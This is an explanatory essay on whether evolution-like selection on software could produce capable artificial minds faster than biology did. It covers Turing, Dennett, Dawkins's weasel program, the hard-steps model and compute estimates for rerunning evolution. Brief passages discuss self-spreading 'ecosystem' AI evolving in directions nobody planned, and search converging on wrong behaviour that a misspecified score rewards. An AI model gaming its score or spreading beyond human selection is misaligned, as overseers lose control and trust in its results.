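# Whether evolution without understanding can produce capable artificial minds faster than biology did

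## The argument and the terms it rests on

In natural selection, variants that get copied more become more common. Over about four billion years, this process led from single cells to animals that do mathematics, without a designer who understood brains. Computer scientists have long run the same process on software, using programs that copy candidate solutions to a problem, alter the copies, score them and keep the best. The question is whether this kind of selection could produce capable artificial minds, and do so much faster than biology produced human ones. Researchers have discussed versions of this question since the first computers, and it has become more practical now that AI systems modify and test other AI systems.

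The argument that it could has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, and nothing in the process understood what intelligence is or how to build it.
2. Selection works on any material that carries copied, varying information, provided the variations affect how much gets copied. Software is such a material.
3. Software removes limits that slowed biology, such as generations that last years and inheritance that runs only from parent to offspring.
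4. So selection acting on software could produce capable artificial minds in far less time than biology took.
5. Since nobody involved needs to understand the result, the process could also go in directions nobody planned.

The argument has gaps. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't show that this was likely, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it happened. Philosophers call this bias an observation selection effect. Selection acting on software may also never produce a mind, and removing a limit on a process speeds it up only if that limit was slowing it down.

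### From Turing to Dennett

Turing (1950) proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He did not expect a good child program at the first attempt. An experimenter would try one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution: the structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. He hoped the process would be "more expeditious than evolution", because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. An experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can also think of a change that would fix it, whereas mutations in nature are random.

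Both of Turing's reasons for expecting a speed-up involve understanding. Variation is blind when changes are made without information about which will help, and informed when they are proposed by something that predicts which will help, such as a programmer or a language model. Much of Turing's speed-up comes from informed variation. Yet he expected the teacher to remain "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil.

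The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that evolved intelligence should give engineers confidence, much as birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible before people managed it (quoted in Shulman and Bostrom, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, 2012). Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued from two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long, by which he meant within centuries. He reasoned that evolution needs no "antecedent intelligence or forethought", so people, who have both, should produce intelligence much faster. He allowed that a critic might reply that evolution needed enormous luck or a history too complex to duplicate. He also conceded that every route to AI, including artificial evolution, had by then disappointed its pioneers.

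Moravec and Chalmers treat evolution as proof that intelligence can be produced, and leave engineers to work out how. Shulman and Bostrom call this the argument from problem difficulty. It holds that because blind evolution produced intelligence, the problem cannot be extremely hard, and clever people will therefore solve it somehow. This requires some independent reason to trust that they can. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish it from a more literal argument, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, in which engineers run selection on computers fast enough to repeat the work of natural selection, relying on computing power instead of cleverness. Premises 1 to 3 belong to this second argument, so the success of AI systems that engineers designed and trained on human writing does little to support them.

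No one making this argument, from Turing on, promised much speed from blind variation alone. Even the boldest early forecast of fast artificial evolution, by Farmer and Belin (1991) in *Artificial Life*, relied on intelligence. They expected artificial organisms to change extremely rapidly because their reproduction would be partly under conscious control. This would make their evolution partly Lamarckian, since each generation could inherit what the previous one had acquired.

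The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the clearest statement of the idea that understanding is dispensable. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (2009), he builds on a passage by Robert MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin who complained in 1868 that, if Darwin was right, a perfect and beautiful machine could come from a maker with no idea how to build one. MacKenzie meant this as a reduction to absurdity, but Dennett accepted it as a fair summary and compared Darwin's idea to Turing's. Before Turing, computers were people who had to understand arithmetic to do their jobs. Turing broke the job into steps so small that a machine could carry them out without understanding arithmetic. In his 2012 essay *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, Dennett called what Darwin and Turing had both discovered "competence without comprehension".

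### What selection needs

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard conditions for evolution by natural selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970). A population evolves this way while individuals differ (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so it can be genetic or cultural. Resources don't have to be scarce either, since two strains of bacteria in unlimited broth undergo selection if one divides faster.

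Lewontin used experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues to show how little natural selection requires. They mixed RNA molecules with a copying enzyme and the building blocks of RNA. Copying errors produced variants, and those that were copied faster took over the mixture. When the experimenters added a substance that hinders copying, the ordinary molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. A variant's fitness, or how much it gets copied relative to others, therefore depends on both the variant and its surroundings. If selection can act on loose molecules in a tube, there is no obvious reason it could not act on computer files.

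Meeting the three conditions does not guarantee that a population will evolve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects counterexamples, including populations in which several variants coexist at an equilibrium, so nothing changes. The philosopher Samir Okasha pointed out that a trait can also be both useful and heritable on average without spreading, because the parents with the most offspring may not be the ones whose offspring resemble them. This could easily happen with software. A company may run a million copies of a successful program, but if its engineers write the next version from scratch, whatever made the old one successful may not carry over.

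### The evolutionary loop and gradient descent

An evolutionary algorithm turns Lewontin's conditions into a procedure. Suppose the aim is a controller that makes a simulated robot walk.

1. Create a population of candidates, say 100 lists of random numbers that set how the robot's joints move.
2. Run each candidate in the simulator and score it, here by the distance the robot covers before it falls.
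3. Keep the ten best as parents and delete the rest.
4. Copy the parents until there are 100 candidates again, with small random changes in each copy. Many programs also splice two parents together.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when a score is good enough or the computing budget runs out.

In nature, fitness can be measured afterwards from how much an organism was copied, whereas here the programmer's score decides in advance what gets copied. Scoring typically takes the most computation, as Shulman and Bostrom note, and it takes even more for a mind, because a fair test may have to simulate a brain's development, learning and thought before it yields any score. Nothing in the loop understands walking, but a person chose which numbers to vary, what to reward and what world to simulate, and each of those choices can build in much of what that person knows.

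Most current AI comes from a different method, gradient descent. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are its parameters, and there can be billions of them. Training starts from a measure of error, such as how badly the network predicts the next word of a text. Because the error varies smoothly with the parameters, calculus gives a slope for each one, which is how much the error would rise or fall if that parameter went up slightly. The program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error (new value = old value − step size × slope) and repeats with fresh examples. One pass yields slopes for all the parameters and takes only a few times as much computation as running the network, whereas one test in an evolutionary algorithm typically yields a single score for a whole candidate. Turing saw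 this difficulty in teaching by reward and punishment alone, where the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Gradient descent is not selection, because it adjusts one network and needs no population of competing copies. Like evolution, though, it has no foresight, and the engineers who run it do not choose the final parameter values.

### Who or what lacks understanding

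The phrase "without understanding" can apply to the process, to the people who run it, or to the mind it produces. Premise 1 concerns only the process. Natural selection has no model of what it is producing, whereas a loop in which a language model proposes the changes has an imperfect one.

How much people guide the evolution is a matter of degree. A dog breeder can produce a better sheepdog without knowing any genetics, so long as he can recognise one. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems spread by their own success. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* calls the breeder case domestication. Breeders at least know what they are selecting for, even if they cannot explain the results. In an ecosystem nobody has to choose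 what to select for, so conclusion 5, about unplanned directions, applies more strongly there.

A process without comprehension can build things that comprehend, as evolution did when it produced people. It also produced termites, whose mounds Dennett likes to compare with Gaudí's basilica in Barcelona. The two look alike, but no termite planned the mound. The physicist Roger Penrose doubted that natural selection could ever evolve algorithms able to judge whether other algorithms are valid. Dennett answered that selection need not do this in a single cascade, because it can produce processes that themselves search and judge, each layer more discerning than the one beneath. He also denied that there is a sharp line between real and approximate understanding. One can reject that and still accept premise 1, because whether an evolved artificial mind would understand anything is a separate question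 from whether anything understood how to make it.

### What counts as faster

"Faster" can mean at least four things: less calendar time, fewer generations, fewer candidates tested, or less computation, which researchers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A process can be faster by one measure and slower by another.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) measures the speed of adaptation in generations. It compares two kinds of population. In the first, each lineage's behaviour is fixed, so the population adapts only as the better-suited lineages multiply. In the second, agents learn, pass on what they learned, and generate several variants of themselves each generation, keeping the best. If learning works well enough, the second kind adapts in fewer generations. More variants always help, but in the most favourable case the gain in the rate of adaptation grows only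 as about 2 log *n*, where *n* is the number of variants. Going from 10 variants to 100 therefore adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, but each step requires ten times as many tests, which a count of generations leaves out.

Calendar time also hides how much computation a search takes when many trials run in parallel. Lo and Zhao open with OpenAI's system of AI agents, which reached a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in about 88 hours. Roughly 10,000 agents ran at once, for a total of as much as 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of work for one agent. Natural selection also ran its trials in parallel, across every organism alive, and it didn't need to simulate the physics. Software could take far fewer years than biology and still use more computation.

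### Dawkins's phrase

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins described a toy program that is the best-known demonstration of what selection adds to chance. Its target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including spaces. Each character can be any of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27^28 possible strings, or about 10^40. A computer that typed a billion random strings a second would need about 4 × 10^23 years to type that many.

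Dawkins's program started from one random string, made copies with occasional random errors, kept whichever copy most resembled the target, and bred from that. It reached the target in 43 generations on the first run, and in 64 and 41 on two others. If each generation had 100 copies (an assumed figure, for scale), 64 generations would test 6,400 strings out of 10^40 possible ones. The first run took about half an hour in the programming language BASIC, and a version rewritten in Pascal took 11 seconds. The errors were blind to the target throughout. The program progressed by keeping partial successes and building on them, which biologists call cumulative selection.

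The example overstates the power of selection. Dawkins himself said it is misleading, because evolution has no distant target against which to compare each generation. In his program, the target never changes and every correct letter raises the score, so the search splits into 28 small searches of 27 options each. Someone who changed one letter at a time and watched the score would need at most 756 trials.

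Suppose instead that the program rewards only complete words. Seven correct letters of METHINKS get no reward, so blind variation must produce all eight at once, a chance of one in 27^8, or about one in 280 billion. If the program rewards only the complete line, selection cannot act until the search is over, and the odds return to one in 10^40. The copying, the errors and the computer stay the same in each case, and only the fitness landscape changes. A fitness landscape is the map from every possible design to its fitness, which biologists picture as terrain with peaks and valleys. Dawkins could build a smooth slope to the peak because he already knew the target line.

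If the target is misspelled, the program will find the misspelling just as quickly. Lo and Zhao prove more generally that when the score departs from what the designers intended, more search only speeds convergence on the wrong behaviour, while measured performance keeps improving.

Nobody can write out a target for minds, as Dawkins did for his program. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) counts the programs that would fit in one terabyte of memory and gets a number with about 2.4 trillion digits. Nearly all of them crash or loop forever. The size of that space is less discouraging than it looks, since Dawkins's program found its target among 10^40 strings. Much depends on whether a series of small improvements, each useful by itself, can lead through the space to intelligence.

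## The biological record: how long intelligence took, how much luck it needed and what a repeat would cost

Natural selection led from single cells to people through small, useful changes, so at least one such path to intelligence exists. That alone does not show how many such paths there are or how easily selection finds one. The history of life offers some evidence on both questions, along with the raw figures for estimating how much computation a repeat on computers would take.

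### From first life to humans

The main dates are below. Those for the oldest events could be wrong by hundreds of millions of years. The dates for shared ancestors are the ones Shulman and Bostrom use.

| Event | Approximate time before the present |
|---|---|
| Earth forms | 4.54 billion years |
| First life | 4 billion years |
| Oxygen from photosynthesis builds up in the air | 2.4 billion years |
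| Complex cells, with a nucleus | 1.7 billion years |
| First animals with neurons | 600 million years |
| Last common ancestor of humans and octopuses | at least 560 million years |
| Last common ancestor of humans and crows | 300 million years |
| Last common ancestor of humans and elephants | 100 million years |
| Last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees | 6 million years |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years |

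Life spent about 85 percent of its history without neurons, and much of that time may be irrelevant to an argument about minds. Engineers can run computers on mains electricity, so they don't have to reinvent the chemistry by which cells obtain energy, and a large part of natural selection may have gone into chemistry of that kind. On this view, the relevant search began with the first nervous systems and took some 600 million years. The computer scientist Eric Baum disagreed in *What is Thought?* (2004), arguing that the genome's organisation, which is much older than neurons, is a valuable way of representing designs for an evolutionary search.

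Baum also estimated, very roughly, that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived on Earth, and concluded that evolution cannot have searched the possible genomes by brute force. A stretch of DNA only 100 letters long already has about 10^60 possible versions. So, at least on this planet, selection must have been able to build on a series of small improvements.

### Clever animals on separate branches

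Some other animals evolved intelligence separately from humans. The ancestor that humans share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, and earthworms and nematodes also descend from it. Octopuses evolved large central nervous systems, with more nerve tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have. They remember, communicate visually and use tools.

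Crows evolved intelligence by another route. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and deceive other birds to protect their food stores. Elephants use tools, have some sense of number and pass the mirror test by recognising their own reflections. One review that Shulman and Bostrom cite rates elephants as comparable to the non-human great apes.

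These animals belong to separate lineages that evolved the same ability independently, which biologists call convergent evolution. This suggests that the evolution of clever animals from worms did not depend on a single freak accident. In one respect, these animals are better evidence than humans of how easily intelligence evolves.

### Planets where it failed

Observers can only find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved, however rare those planets are. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this observation selection effect with two cases. In the easy case, workable designs for intelligence are common, a smooth series of improvements leads to them, and most planets with life end up with intelligent inhabitants. In the hard case, such designs are so rare that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Because of the selection effect, we can't tell from human evolution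 alone which case is true.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such a position, and the two leading rules give different answers in a simple thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. A person who knows all this finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms and has to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

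Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she were randomly drawn from all the observers in some reference class, such as everyone God created. Before she learns her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. Learning her number therefore shifts the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of heads, a probability of 100/101.

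Under the self-indication assumption, her own existence is also evidence for the hypothesis with more observers. Tails would create a hundred times as many people, so she starts at 100 to 1 in favour of tails. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, so she ends at even odds.

Applied to evolution, self-indication heavily favours the easy case, because that case contains 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like those on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if the biological evidence favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the easy one. But if intelligence usually evolved quickly, few observers would find themselves on a planet where it took over four billion years, or in a galaxy with no visible aliens. Self-indication may therefore favour something in between,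 where intelligence evolves fairly reliably but slowly.

The self-indication assumption is an uncomfortable way to settle how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, because fossil evidence could do little to change its conclusion. It also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like those on Earth, provided one gave that idea any chance beforehand. Anyone who thinks the history of life should count for more has to use the self-sampling assumption or something like it.

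Under the self-sampling assumption, human intelligence is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because every evolved observer would find that intelligence had evolved on its planet. But the presence of a trait that observers could do without is evidence that the trait evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom's example is echolocation. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 percent of planets like Earth or on all of them. Finding bats on Earth should make her think the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first. The same reasoning applies to the intelligence of octopuses and crows, because humans would have existed whether or not those animals were intelligent.

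Convergence still supports only limited conclusions. Shulman, in slides on the same subject, lists three possibilities that fit it. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily. The jump from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus to that of a human may have been the improbable part. Or the wormlike ancestor may have had a brain plan that was unusually easy to extend, in which case all its clever descendants owe their success to one piece of luck.

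Eyes show how that last possibility could work. They evolved separately in many lineages and differ widely in structure, yet all use opsin proteins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once. A later lucky event could also have helped several lineages at once. If large brains could spread among mammals and birds only after an asteroid removed most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, then crows and elephants benefited from the same accident as humans and are not fully independent cases.

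A crow's intelligence may not be the kind that can grow into a human's. Chess programs beat every human player, but engineers cannot turn them into general thinkers by making them larger. But the lack of a second species at the human level proves little about how hard that level is to reach. Humans have occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and driven other species extinct, so the first species to reach that level may prevent a second from doing so.

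Convergence is therefore most informative about the stretch between the first nervous systems and the intelligence of elephants and crows. Knowing about that stretch is useful to engineers if the hard part of building minds is designing brains. For the rest of the path, the best available evidence is timing.

### Carter's hard steps

Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's roughly 10-billion-year life. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this coincidence needs explaining. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024), Carter assumed that biological evolution and the physics of stars are unrelated, so intelligence could typically need any length of time to evolve.

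If the typical time for intelligence to evolve were far shorter than the Sun's lifetime, humans should have appeared on a much younger Earth. It would be an odd coincidence if the two times were about equal. If the typical time is far longer, most planets run out of time, and on the few where intelligence does evolve, it tends to appear late. Carter chose this last option, which makes intelligent life rare.

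He supposed that a few of the steps towards intelligence were hard, meaning that each would on average take longer than a planet stays habitable. Let each of *n* hard steps have a small, constant chance per year, written r1, r2 and so on, and let the steps occur in order. The chance that all of them are complete by time *t* is then approximately

r1 × r2 × … × rn × t^n / n!

Among planets that complete all *n* hard steps before their habitable period *T* ends, the share that had finished by time *t* is (t/T)^n, which does not depend on the rates of the steps. The completion times of the steps on these planets are distributed like *n* random points on a line of length *T*, which divide the line into *n* + 1 pieces of equal average length. So the average gap between hard steps, and the average time left after the last one, is T/(n + 1).

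The economist Robin Hanson imagined someone with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so hardly anyone succeeds. Among those who do, the two easy locks take about their usual average times, but the three hard ones all take about equally long. Even if one of the hard locks needed a million years on average, it would take between 0.2 and 0.3 hours in the successful runs.

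This calculation assumes that Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain before the brightening Sun evaporates the oceans. Setting the average time left over, T/(n + 1), equal to 1.1 billion years gives *n* = 4. Other values are possible, but larger ones are increasingly unlikely. With seven hard steps, the average time left over would be about 0.7 billion years, and only 0.8^7, or 21 percent, of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. That share falls to about 1 percent with 20 steps and about 2 in 10 billion with 100.

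This rules out the discouraging possibility that intelligence needed hundreds of lucky breaks in a row. Between the few hard steps, evolution must have worked at roughly its apparent pace, without help from the selection effect. The model also makes it unlikely that the last stretch contained several hard steps. If the last of four hard steps finished only recently, the other three are spread at random over the previous 4.4 billion years, and the chance that any of them also fell within the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees is about 0.4 percent.

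However, the timing puts no limit on how hard any single step was, because the rates cancelled. A step with odds of 1 in 10^1000 would produce the same dates as one with odds of 1 in 10. Shulman and Bostrom describe another kind of failure that the timing would not reveal. Suppose nervous systems arise quickly on most planets, the first design to appear takes over every niche, and most first designs cannot be extended to human level. Few planets would then produce intelligence, but those that did would have ordinary timelines.

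### Whether the steps were improbable at all

Researchers have proposed many candidates for the hard steps. Carter suggested one or two, the genetic code and the last advance in brain development. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed ten in 1986. Mills and colleagues use a working list of five: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, unlike image-forming eyes, which evolved perhaps 40 times.

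The gaps between the candidates average 0.84 billion years, close to the figure of about 0.9 billion that Carter's formula gives for five steps in 5.5 billion years. This match is weaker support than it seems, because the formula describes only an average. Random completion times would normally leave very uneven gaps, but the longest gap here is only two or three times the shortest. People also chose these events from a long history, partly because they look like milestones.

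Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. They reject Carter's assumption that life evolved on a schedule unrelated to the planet and its star. For most of its history the Earth's surface could not have supported humans, and they argue that it may not have supported complex cells or animals either until conditions changed. Animals, for instance, could not have thrived before there was enough oxygen. On this account, evolution took each step fairly soon after the environment allowed it, and humans appeared late because the Earth took a long time to develop the conditions they need.

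A step that happened only once wasn't necessarily improbable either. Other lineages may have taken it and died out, or the first to take it may have occupied the niche and shut out the rest, as humans may have done. Barrow and Tipler tried to rule out lost lineages by requiring that a step involve many genes, since such a trait should leave traces in surviving descendants. Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but don't claim to have refuted it. Deciding between the two depends on geological evidence about what the Earth was like just before each transition.

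How quickly software could repeat evolution depends partly on why biology took four billion years. If evolution spent a billion of those years waiting for oxygen, that period isn't evidence of how long the search for complex life takes, and software would not have to wait. On Carter's account, the delay reflects how unlikely the steps were, and a computer rerun could face the same odds.

### The arithmetic of a repeat

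The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on how much computation evolution used, and some researchers have tried to put a number on it.

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons, because scoring a candidate mind may mean running its brain. They take 10^19 insects alive at any time, give each the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, and get 10^24. Another factor of ten covers all other animals, for a total of 10^25. (Humans before farming barely register, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.) The cost of simulating a neuron depends on the detail:

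- very abstract models, which treat groups of neurons together, need about 1 to 10 FLOP per second per neuron;
- simple models of single neurons need about 1,000;
- the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, needs 1.2 million;
- the most detailed models need another 1,000 to 10,000 times as much, or up to about 10^10.

They then compress a billion years of evolution into one year of computing, which multiplies the required speed by 10^9. The paper gives the result as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. The upper figure is right (10^25 neurons × 10^9 × 10^10 = 10^44), but the lower one should be a thousand times higher. With the lowest estimate of 1 FLOP per second per neuron, the result is 10^25 × 10^9 × 1 = 10^34. For the result to be 10^31, a neuron would have to need only one operation every 1,000 seconds.

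The correction strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10^16 FLOP per second, and commodity computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that pace, a gap of 15 orders of magnitude would take a century to close, and the real gap of 18 would take 120 years.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known later estimate in a 2020 report that forecast AI progress from several biological comparisons. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes the calculation in full. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10^4 FLOP per second. With 10^21 such animals alive at a time, their brains together performed 10^25 FLOP per second. Neurons have existed for about 600 million years, which she rounded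 to 10^16 seconds, giving a total of 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra's estimate is a total, while Shulman and Bostrom give a rate. Over a year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, their corrected range comes to between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Cotra's total, spread over one year, would need 3 × 10^33 FLOP per second. Her estimate is therefore close to the low end of the earlier, corrected range, although the two estimates cover different animals and assume different amounts of computation. The agreement shouldn't inspire much confidence, because even for the human brain, published estimates run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second, and no one knows which level of detail matters.

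Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* describes another approach, in which the researcher Ege Erdil starts from energy. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules from the Sun each year, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Dividing the first by the second gives an upper limit on how much computing the planet could have done each year. After large deductions for inefficiency and for energy that had nothing to do with evolution, Erdil estimated about 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

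Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of a human body, reasoning that the average joule of sunlight powered less computing than a joule of food does in a person. They put the upper bound at about 1.8 × 10^40 FLOP, although their results table gives 1.67 × 10^40. Their best guess by the same method is a thousand times lower.

The figure does not clearly follow from the method. A human body runs on about 100 watts, and Cotra estimates that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second. At that efficiency, a billion years of sunlight would power around 4 × 10^46 FLOP. The published bound must therefore include further reductions of more than a millionfold. Its reliability depends on those reductions, so it is a less secure improvement on 10^41 than its precision suggests.

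### What the estimates leave out

All the figures based on neurons leave out the animals' environment. Sempere compares this with AlphaGo, the program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level. Training it meant simulating the board as well as its network, because the network would otherwise have had nothing to respond to. A simulation of evolution would likewise have to compute the environment that natural selection already had.

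The computation needed to simulate an environment depends almost entirely on how detailed it is. The game *Minecraft* needs a computer capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running one such machine for the whole history of neurons would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41. But one game world could not hold 10^21 worms, and if each worm needed its own, the total would be 5 × 10^48. The blogger Meandering Moose supposed that every atom mattered and reached 10^60 by assuming one operation per atom per second, which is probably far too few. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to identify the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve before giving up.

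Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment would probably be better for evolving a mind than a copy of the Earth if its designers built it to reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving rather than fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. A test of competence might also need far fewer operations than simulating a brain over a whole lifetime. They also considered using robots, which would live in the physical world as animals do and so wouldn't need a simulated one. But robots have to operate in real time, so important developments might take millions of years.

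The larger savings would come from selecting for intelligence on purpose. Natural selection favors traits that increase reproduction, and intelligence often doesn't. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature. In a dangerous environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from what it learns. Much of the selection in nature acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the competition between parasites and immune systems, and it eliminated the same lethal mutations again and again.

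An engineer could avoid much of this waste, for example by setting a smooth series of increasingly hard intelligence tests. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether that would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. But writing such tests takes some understanding of intelligence, which natural selection did not need.

The need for luck could instead raise the amount of computation required. If only one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation, as in one of Hanson's models, a single rerun of Earth's history would almost certainly fail. Running one world for longer would take less computation than running 10^20 copies. By Carter's formula the chance of success grows as t^n, so with six hard steps, running a world about 2,000 times as long raises the chance by a factor of 10^20. Reasoning along these lines, Erdil put the correction for luck at no more than a factor of a million. He thought no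 correction might be needed if the abilities that matter most appeared within the last 10 million years, after the last hard step.

### The gap to present training runs

The largest training run that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, listed in its mid-2026 summary was for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports a newer estimate, from the New York Times, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP, some 50 million times as much as the company's first GPT model in 2018. Such figures are rough. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI infers the computation from a model's test scores, and in checks against known cases the inferred figures were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size matters little in a comparison with the estimates for evolution.

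| Estimate | Total FLOP | FLOP per second if spread over one year |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, as printed | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 | 10^31 to 10^44 |
| The same, recalculated | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 | 10^34 to 10^44 |
| Cotra | 10^41 | 3 × 10^33 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper bound | 1.8 × 10^40 | 6 × 10^32 |
| Erdil, from sunlight | 10^45 | 3 × 10^37 |
| Meandering Moose, every atom | 10^60 | 3 × 10^52 |
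| Grok 4, according to Epoch AI | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^19 |

Cotra's total is about 200 trillion times the Grok 4 run, or 100 trillion times the newer figure. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, one of the largest in operation, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second. Running continuously, the centre would need more than 4 trillion years to reach Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP, about a thousand times the age of the Earth. By this measure natural selection was fast, because an immense number of small, efficient brains were working at once. A literal copy of the process on today's machines would be far slower.

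The compute used in training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, it would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 20 years. Present hardware could not sustain that growth, because at New Carlisle's energy use per FLOP, a run of that size would take all the energy that the Earth absorbs from the Sun in some 40,000 years. A rerun of evolution therefore depends on much better chips, a search that needs much less compute, or both. Shulman and Bostrom mention possible savings of 5, 10 and 25 orders of magnitude. Savings of 5 or 10 would leave a rerun out of reach, while 25 would bring even their highest estimate of the compute needed down to the size of a training run that has already happened. The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on the size of this saving, which could lie anywhere between 5 and 25 orders of magnitude.

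The gap is a poor guide to how far off capable AI is. Models trained with about a hundred-trillionth of Cotra's figure already carry out many tasks that take people hours. They learned by gradient descent on human writing, so they show that engineers who can draw on what evolved minds have produced don't need 10^41 FLOP, but not that blind selection could succeed with as little compute as these models used. Ahuja and Schmidt illustrate the mismatch with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Its training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which in Cotra's estimate equals two seconds of brain activity in an average ancestral population of worms. That equivalence gives little idea of what GPT-4 can do. Ahuja and Schmidt suspect that counting operations may be the wrong measure, and recall a comparison with someone trying to predict the first spaceship by tracking how large ocean ships were getting.

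Cotra treated the evolution figure as a soft upper bound and gave it 10 percent of the weight in her forecast. One critic, Marius Hobbhahn, thought 3 percent was enough because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. The forecast put human-level AI in the 2050s, which now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected better algorithms to make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200 percent. Her estimates of spending and the price of computing were close. Removing the evolution figure and the other extreme comparisons would barely have changed her dates. Her 10^41 figure is still untested because no one has run the kind of search it describes.

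## Mathematical limits on the speed of blind selection

Estimates of the compute that evolution used include any compute it wasted. Population geneticists have asked how fast selection could work at best. They treat selection as adding information to a population and look for an upper limit on the bits it can add per generation. Computer scientists have asked which designs selection can find in a reasonable time, however quickly the generations pass.

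### What a bit of selection costs

Suppose one bacterium in 1,024 carries a gene variant that protects it against an antibiotic. Without the antibiotic, the variant has a 1 in 1,024 chance of spreading to the whole population by luck, because every bacterium is equally likely to become the ancestor of all later ones. With the antibiotic, the variant is almost certain to spread. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined the amount of genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability of getting the same result by chance. A variant that starts at frequency *p* and becomes universal therefore adds log2(1/*p*) bits, which is 10 bits in this example because 1,024 is 2^10.

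In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, Watkins imagines Alice, a geneticist in prison who can send messages only by catching wild fruit flies and choosing which ones breed. On an agreed day she releases the last generation, and her colleague Bob catches one fly and reads its genome. He may catch only one because each organism has to carry the whole design for itself. The length of the longest message Alice can send this way is the amount of information selection can put into a genome.

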